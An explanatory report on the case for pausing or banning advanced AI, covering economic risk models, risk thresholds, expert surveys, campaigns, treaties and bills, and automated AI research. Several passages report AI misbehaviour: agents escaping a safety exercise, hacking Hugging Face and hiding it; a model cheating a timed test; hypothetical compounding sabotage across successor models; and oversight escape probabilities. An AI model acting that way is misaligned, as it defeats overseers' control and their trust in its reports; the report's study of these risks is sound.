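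Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent. That description fits the first model better than the later ones, which often favour waiting for months or years. A more basic limitation is that Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that his own 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's future safer. He adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

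### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g of 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of extinction. After T years, people who started with consumption c₀ have c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). It is best to stop using the AI when

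v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, based on a typical value of $250,000 for a year of life and annual consumption of about $40,000 per person. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10 and the AI is worth using until v(c) reaches 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which v(c) already exceeds, so people should stop at once. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and nobody could reliably tell whether the true risk is 1% or 2%.

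How long people should run the AI also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Jones represents this with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

The constant ū makes life better than death, and a higher γ means extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. When γ is 1, utility is ū + ln c, so doubling consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people are. With δ at 1%, people should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, utility can never rise above ū. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

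Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare with AI when humanity survives, the highest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

This gives the following limits:

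| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Most of the gap between Jones's lower limits and Bostrom's 97% exists because Bostrom assumes an enormous gain in life expectancy. A government considering a pause would therefore need to know how likely AI is to extend lives, not just how fast it would make the economy grow.

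Putting more weight on the future can raise or lower the limit. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, the extra weight lowers the limit from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result makes sense only if rejecting AI now means giving up those longer lives for good. If people could get the same medicine after a delay, future generations would have far less to gain from taking the risk now.

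Jones acknowledges that his models leave out delay, and that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk as far as it can. His models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the analysis to pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected his results on the best pause, and that the corrected version favours pausing under some assumptions.

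### How much safety a delay would buy

Bostrom can choose any rate of safety progress for his tables, but a regulator has to rely on the actual rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. He models a regulator who wants to hold the risk to about 1% a month, as in AI Futures Project's example, but won't delay any milestone by more than a year because a rival might catch up.

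Gan takes his numbers from the same group's judgments. At full speed, AI would go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without new safety work, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to this work, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17. The company has 30 months (the original 18 plus the permitted 12), but it also needs time and computing power to develop the models. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both limits.

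One plan that can work is for the company to spend the first months entirely on safety research and then follow its normal course of development a year late. Its computing power would quadruple in that year, so development would take an eighth of it instead of half, and much of the rest could go to more safety work. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, but they show how much could depend on what a company does during a pause.

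Gan also separates the danger of using a powerful model from the danger of training a stronger one. Slowing down does not by itself reduce either danger, because the existing model stays in use for longer and each advance still brings its own risk. A pause in which companies used all their computing power to serve customers would leave none for safety research. It might still give people time to prepare in other ways, but it would produce little of the safety progress that makes delay worthwhile in these analyses.

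### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

In some industries, regulators set a maximum acceptable risk in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe several such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

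AI would fail such a standard on many estimates. A 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over 50 years would give each person a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit. Even AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, more than a thousand times that limit.

Choosing which industry's standard AI should meet is harder. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Regulators have often copied limits from one another instead of comparing costs and benefits themselves. Copying makes less sense for AI, which could bring far larger benefits than a new power station and could also kill far more people.

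To compare its risk with a limit, a company also has to estimate that risk. There are few AI accidents to learn from, and experts have a poor understanding of how the systems fail. A company that wants to continue can use this uncertainty to produce a low estimate. It might count only the risk it adds beyond what its competitors already create. Several companies could then each justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others.

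For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without settling them. They mainly suggest using the limits to choose capability thresholds. A regulator could first decide how much AI can be allowed to increase the chance of a biological attack. Experts would then work out the steps an attacker would need to take, and estimate how much help from a model would push the risk over the limit. Companies would test whether a model can give that much help, which is easier than estimating the chance of an attack each time they train a model. This would address Campos's complaint that Anthropic had set no limit on risk.

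To estimate the danger more directly, Max Tegmark and his co-authors define the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They name it after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, he supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. If developers had to make a similar calculation before proceeding, the result could serve as a trigger for a pause.

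Tegmark and his co-authors propose to estimate the probability from how often overseers succeed in controlling AI systems more capable than themselves. They note that researchers would need to run such tests in more realistic settings, and that the total risk grows with each attempt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts would be about 39%. In Compton's case, physicists could calculate the risk from known nuclear reactions, but AI researchers have no equally reliable theory of how a system more capable than its overseers will behave.

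### Surveys of AI researchers

Without such a theory, people often turn to expert opinion. The largest published survey is Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three ways, and each respondent saw at most one version:

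| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The wording evidently shifted the answers by at least as much as many of the differences people argue about.

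Individual answers also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Although the researchers as a group took the danger seriously, only about 35% chose slower progress, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed.

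Newer evidence has not narrowed the range. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another round of the survey in 2024, but the results had not appeared when the group wrote it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event before it began, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. This shows how much the result depends on who is asked, but not that opinion has shifted, because the audience had chosen to attend and the wording was slightly different. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them.

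AI systems agree with one another much more closely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same writing, probably including earlier surveys.

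Nobody can check these probabilities against past catastrophes of the same kind. Forecasts about AI progress are easier to check, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. Their success at predicting test scores a year ahead is a reason to take their views on progress seriously, but it is little evidence that their risk estimates are accurate. Researchers' longer-range forecasts have also been unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

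Wording can matter even more for people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. A pause triggered by survey estimates above 5% or 10% could therefore depend on how the questions were written.

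Even if the median of 5% were accurate, it would not settle whether a delay is justified, because it is almost exactly Jones's limit for faster growth without longer lives when γ is 2, and far below his limit if AI also halves the death rate. Like opinion polls and lab employees' personal estimates, these surveys also don't measure how much a pause would reduce the risk, which the break-even condition requires. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% should disagree about a one-year pause if one expects it to halve the risk and the other expects it to change nothing.

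## Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Most campaigners for a pause or a ban argue that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has shown that it would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on developers. The campaigners disagree about what would count as proof, and some think nothing could. They rarely calculate how much a delay would reduce the risk.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

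The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023, two months after the open letter. The group kept the letter's limit at GPT-4 but dropped the six-month minimum. It would let developers train more powerful general models only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* suggests resuming once it is possible to build provably safe AI. Even then, PauseAI wants strong democratic control, because it thinks a superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in scans, could continue their work during the pause.

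PauseAI last revised this proposal in October 2024. Most of the models that Epoch AI tracks now rank above GPT-4, so the limit is now below the frontier. Enforcing it today would stop nearly all training of general-purpose models, including many far behind the leaders.

Da Rui and Fournes, writing for the group in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), call the pause a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better means if one appeared. They chose it partly because a movement needs a single clear demand. They think governments will agree to a pause only if there is visible public support, agreement among experts and other influential people, political will in several major powers and a technical plan ready to use. Campaigners must also be able to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI therefore thinks the evidence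 already justifies a pause, but expects governments to need a shock before they act on it.

Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than any human in every domain. It also wants governments to destroy all existing general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level. Governments would start with any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, then lower the limit for all neural networks to 10^12 FLOP.

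Stop AI compares the lower limit of 10^12 operations to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The group seems to have confused the total number of operations with the number per second. A modern AI chip can perform that many operations in about a thousandth of a second, so the limit would outlaw almost every neural network in use. Stop AI would prefer to phase these systems out quickly, even at the risk of infrastructure collapse, because it considers extinction worse.

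No evidence could lift the ban Stop AI wants, because the group argues that no experiment can prove an AI will stay safe forever. It also wants the agency that enforces the ban to employ only people who believe that controlling such AI is impossible. The argument about experiments is correct, but it applies to every technology. It supports a permanent ban only if even a tiny remaining risk of extinction outweighs everything AGI could offer. The hiring rule would exclude anyone likely to notice if the group were wrong.

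### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, attracted much wider support. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. Unlike the 2023 letter, it covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep improving and selling weaker systems. It does not explain how to tell when a system in training is about to become superintelligent.

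According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson also signed. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 letter received, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

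Neither condition specifies how it would be measured. A "broad scientific consensus" might mean that nine in ten AI researchers put the risk of extinction below 1%, or only that most of them think a particular method will work. The result would also depend on which experts were counted, since those who know least about AI safety tend to be the least worried. To measure public support, a government would have to choose a question, the majority required and which countries to include, since a poll of Americans wouldn't show whether people in India or China accept the risk.

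Finke considers two ways to make expert agreement more concrete. Governments could ask a council to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe over a period such as 25 years, or they could publish a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the limits once researchers had solved them. Solutions to the listed problems would be easier to check than the council's estimate, but the list might leave out whatever turned out to be dangerous.

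The institute says it wanted the statement to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Vague wording helps, because people as different as Bannon and Bengio would be unlikely to agree on a detailed test. The same wording would not work in a law, because the two sides could dispute whether the conditions had been met.

### The case against waiting for a warning

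A month before the statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page published under the book's name to promote a march in Washington for a treaty, repeats the book's central claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI.

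Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train an AI until it behaves well on the examples it sees, rather than writing its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They expect a much smarter system to pursue goals its makers never intended, and to take resources that people need to live. As Yudkowsky had argued in 2023, its makers would have no second chance and could not rely on lessons from weaker systems. Since nobody can tell in advance which system will be the first that people cannot stop, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to wait for a clear sign of danger.

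In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues add practical reasons for haste. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train the next one, and use is harder to monitor than training. Chips also spread to more places each year, and governments may start to build secret facilities. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty relies on the judgement of AI safety institutes, which could come too late.

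The main reply is that dangerous abilities will probably develop gradually. In their reviews, Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book assumes a sudden jump in ability but does little to defend that assumption. If progress is gradual, some systems will misbehave while they are still too weak to take over. Researchers could learn from those systems and use the more reliable ones to help make their successors safe. The weaker systems' failures could also serve as the trigger for a pause.

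Scher and colleagues answer that an early AGI might be unable to solve the problem, while a more capable one would be more dangerous to rely on. They also doubt that developers could be confident such a system was really helping. These are good reasons not to depend entirely on AI for safety research, but they do not show that warnings will fail to appear.

At least one warning has appeared. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Nobody died, and OpenAI paused its training, much as the book's critics would expect. But this failure was visible and people could still stop the systems, so it does not show that the last warning before a catastrophe would be as clear, or that every developer would respond.

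### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues saw no political will to adopt their draft when they published it in November 2025. They offered it as an eventual goal that governments could approach in stages, starting by sharing information about chips. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

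The MIRI version would begin with the United States and China, which would form an executive council. Either country could veto decisions by a technical body that ran inspections and adjusted the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want almost every country to join.

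The limits on training compute are as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

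Existing models have a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many of these models were already public, but governments could still prevent large improvements to the models.

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these widely used AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and a cheat with one hidden cluster would make slow progress. Intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips or more. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips would be difficult to find, so inspectors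 would also rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

New chips would be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

They would then have to check what the chips were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables could allow ordinary use while making large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power consumption, install cameras and repeat some of the declared work to see if the results matched. If they could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the facility would have to switch them off.

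The treaty would also prohibit research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer four years from now could use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would take 81 times as much compute today (about four times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4). If the disputed estimate of a 60-fold annual fall is right, most of that gain would come in one year. Without the research restrictions, the treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit until it covered ordinary computers.

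These research restrictions are harder to enforce than the limits on chips, since a few people with ordinary computers could work in secret. Enforcement under the draft relies on there being few people with the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. They admit that governments could misuse such powers, but they think a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom.

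The inspection system has a serious weakness because the United States and China could each block inspections of suspected secret sites on their own territory. Such inspections would need the agreement of the whole executive council, which at first consists only of those two countries. Each could still use its own spies and satellites to monitor the other, but the formal procedure would work best against countries that are not on the council.

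Countries that broke the treaty's rules would first face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would have made no such promise, so the plan carries the same risk of war as Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal.

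One of the draft's assumptions is also weaker now. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Anthropic has since reported that AI is speeding up the company's research. An agreement signed now would probably have to require monitoring of what people use the models for, which the draft describes as more invasive and possibly beyond current methods.

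The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research had succeeded for years, experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They would also want a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI from then on. They leave the details open and do not write these conditions into the treaty. Only the executive council can amend the treaty, and all its members must agree, so either founding member could prolong the restrictions indefinitely. The treaty gives no formal role to public support, which the October statement requires.

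A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre in about that time. The shorter period would make joining less risky for a government that later changed its mind, but would give the remaining members less time to respond.

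### Bills in London and Washington

ControlAI, a London campaign group, has focused on persuading legislators. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent extinction for at least 20 years. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its support as he opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026).

ControlAI also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. Under the bill, anyone who deliberately or recklessly worked towards one could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined 10% of its worldwide turnover.

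In practice, work would have to stop long before a system became that powerful. The bill makes it an offence to try to automate AI research to a substantial extent. Evidence of a substantial risk would also include a meaningful improvement in a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without human direction. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence. This is a capability trigger like those in the companies' frameworks, except that a court would enforce it and better safeguards would not be enough to permit further work.

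The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. Sobel says he is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, though that support does not commit them to a ban. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

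In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill the same month, citing the Hugging Face attack. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models.

Anyone could easily verify that the agency existed and had published its rules, which solves the October statement's measurement problem. But the agency could meet this condition without anyone having learned how to make AI safe, so the protection would depend on the quality of its rules. The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, including any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some existing models might qualify, and the agency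 would then have to supervise their destruction.

### Protests

PauseAI uses protests mainly to show politicians how many voters care. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she needed more public support. They report that 300 people attended a protest in London in 2026, which they call the largest AI safety protest up to then. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had organisers in more than 15 countries.

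Stop AI prefers to disrupt the companies directly, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its civil disobedience to that of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The group says it will never use violence. In late 2025, however, it expelled a co-founder after one of its leaders said the man had punched him. When the co-founder disappeared, Stop AI warned OpenAI and the police that he might be dangerous, and the company locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI will not work with groups it expects to encourage violence.

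In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop its work. Michaël Trazzi, on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, demanded that Demis Hassabis say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers did too. Marchers in San Francisco took up this demand in 2026, asking the chief executives of the main American companies to promise to pause if everyone else did.

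A company could make this promise without giving up its lead. In the two-lab game, the other lab would learn from it that a joint pause was possible. Because conditional promises are easy to make, this one would be more credible if it named the companies that had to stop and the inspections that would confirm they had. Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country would join. Amodei's later rejection of a pause suggests he would not make the same promise.

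Research on other movements gives some support to both kinds of protest. Economists studying the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, compared places where it rained on the day of its 2009 rallies with places that stayed dry. The dry places had larger crowds and later gave more votes to Republicans. This is good evidence that turnout itself mattered, because the weather doesn't depend on people's politics. After Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022, a survey of about 1,400 British people found that those who had become more aware of the group also felt more sympathy for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. But in experiments published in 2020, people who read about blockades and other extreme tactics became less supportive of the movements that used them.

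Stop AI relies on the bolder claim that a peaceful movement will succeed if 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, and Chenoweth has since identified exceptions. The threshold may not apply to a campaign for a new law, which can succeed with fewer people or fail with more. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people, tens of thousands of times as many as attended the London protest.

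### Public opinion

Polls show much wider support than the protests do:

| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 American adults | 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | About 1,100 Americans | 63% said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans |
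| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever |

Only 5% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute poll preferred the status quo, but the question made it sound unattractive by describing it as fast, unregulated development. The 64% also combines people who want a conditional prohibition with those who want a permanent one, and campaigners for stricter rules commissioned three of the four polls. Even so, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one in the Rethink Priorities survey. Stop AI reports that 67% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to limit how powerful models could become, even if American companies might fall behind China.

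These answers show that many people would accept a ban, but not that they would vote for one or keep supporting it if its drawbacks became serious. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge this when they say politicians hear little about AI risk from voters. The polls also leave out the details that the campaigners disagree about, such as who would decide that a system was safe.

In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

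## Automated AI research as the trigger, June 2026

The October 2025 statement called for a halt before superintelligence but gave no way to tell when developers were getting close. On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay that drew attention to an earlier milestone, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human input. Anthropic wrote that RSI had not happened and might never happen, but could come before most institutions were ready.

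### Why RSI might call for a pause

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an advanced enough machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. By 2026, AI companies were treating this as a practical matter. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the essay, put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

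One danger is that models could improve faster than people can test them. Testers are already struggling to keep up. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because that was close to the longest it could measure without writing new tasks.

The other danger is that small faults could grow from one model to the next. An AI that builds its successor might write the training data, the code that grades the answers and the safety tests, so a fault in one model could affect all three. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a thousand, and each new model does so twice as often as the one before. The seventh successor would sabotage about one task in eight. People would have three and a half years to notice if each model took six months to build, but only seven months if each took one month. Nobody has measured such a rate, and the faults might shrink instead,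 since a well-behaved model could find problems that people had missed. Anthropic says this is what it is least certain about in a future with recursive self-improvement.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is attractive as a trigger because automated research could speed up progress on every ability, so nobody has to guess in advance which one will prove catastrophic. But automation comes gradually, and a pause that began only once AI did all the research might come too late. A usable trigger needs an earlier sign, and most of the essay is about possible signs.

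### Code and staff productivity

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines of code it could trace to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. But the share of lines doesn't show who made the important decisions or how much faster the work went.

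Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated how much extra research the code represents. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In a standard economic model, research output then grows with the square root of code output, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. His central estimate is about 2.5 times, partly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. If AI also needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. It would fall further if staff write code of little value because doing so has become easy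 or fun.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's research suggests why. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. People use AI for extra tasks they would not have bothered to do by hand, so a gain in speed can overstate the gain in useful work. They can also misjudge their speed. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but self-reports are still weak evidence.

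Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and guesses that the true figure is about 1.55. It also offers a way to convert such figures into the speed of AI progress. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and about a third of progress comes simply from larger training runs. If AI has the same effect as making staff work L times as fast, then

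speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The estimates above then give these results:

| Source of the estimate | L | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.2 times normal |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.4 times normal |
| Median answer in Anthropic's survey | 4 | 1.8 times normal |
| Needed for a doubling | 5.3 | 2 times normal |

By this formula, even the staff's estimate falls short of the doubling that Anthropic's policy uses as a threshold. But the exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research also finds 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the staff's estimate above the threshold.

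### Experiments with a clear score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI, while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. These results are evidence of how much Claude improved at one kind of task in a year. They do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, because the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

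In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes cheated on this test by moving calculations out of the timed part. The company excluded those attempts.

Another project, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), covered more of the research process. It studied how a weak model can train a stronger one, a small version of the problem people may face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings. They reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

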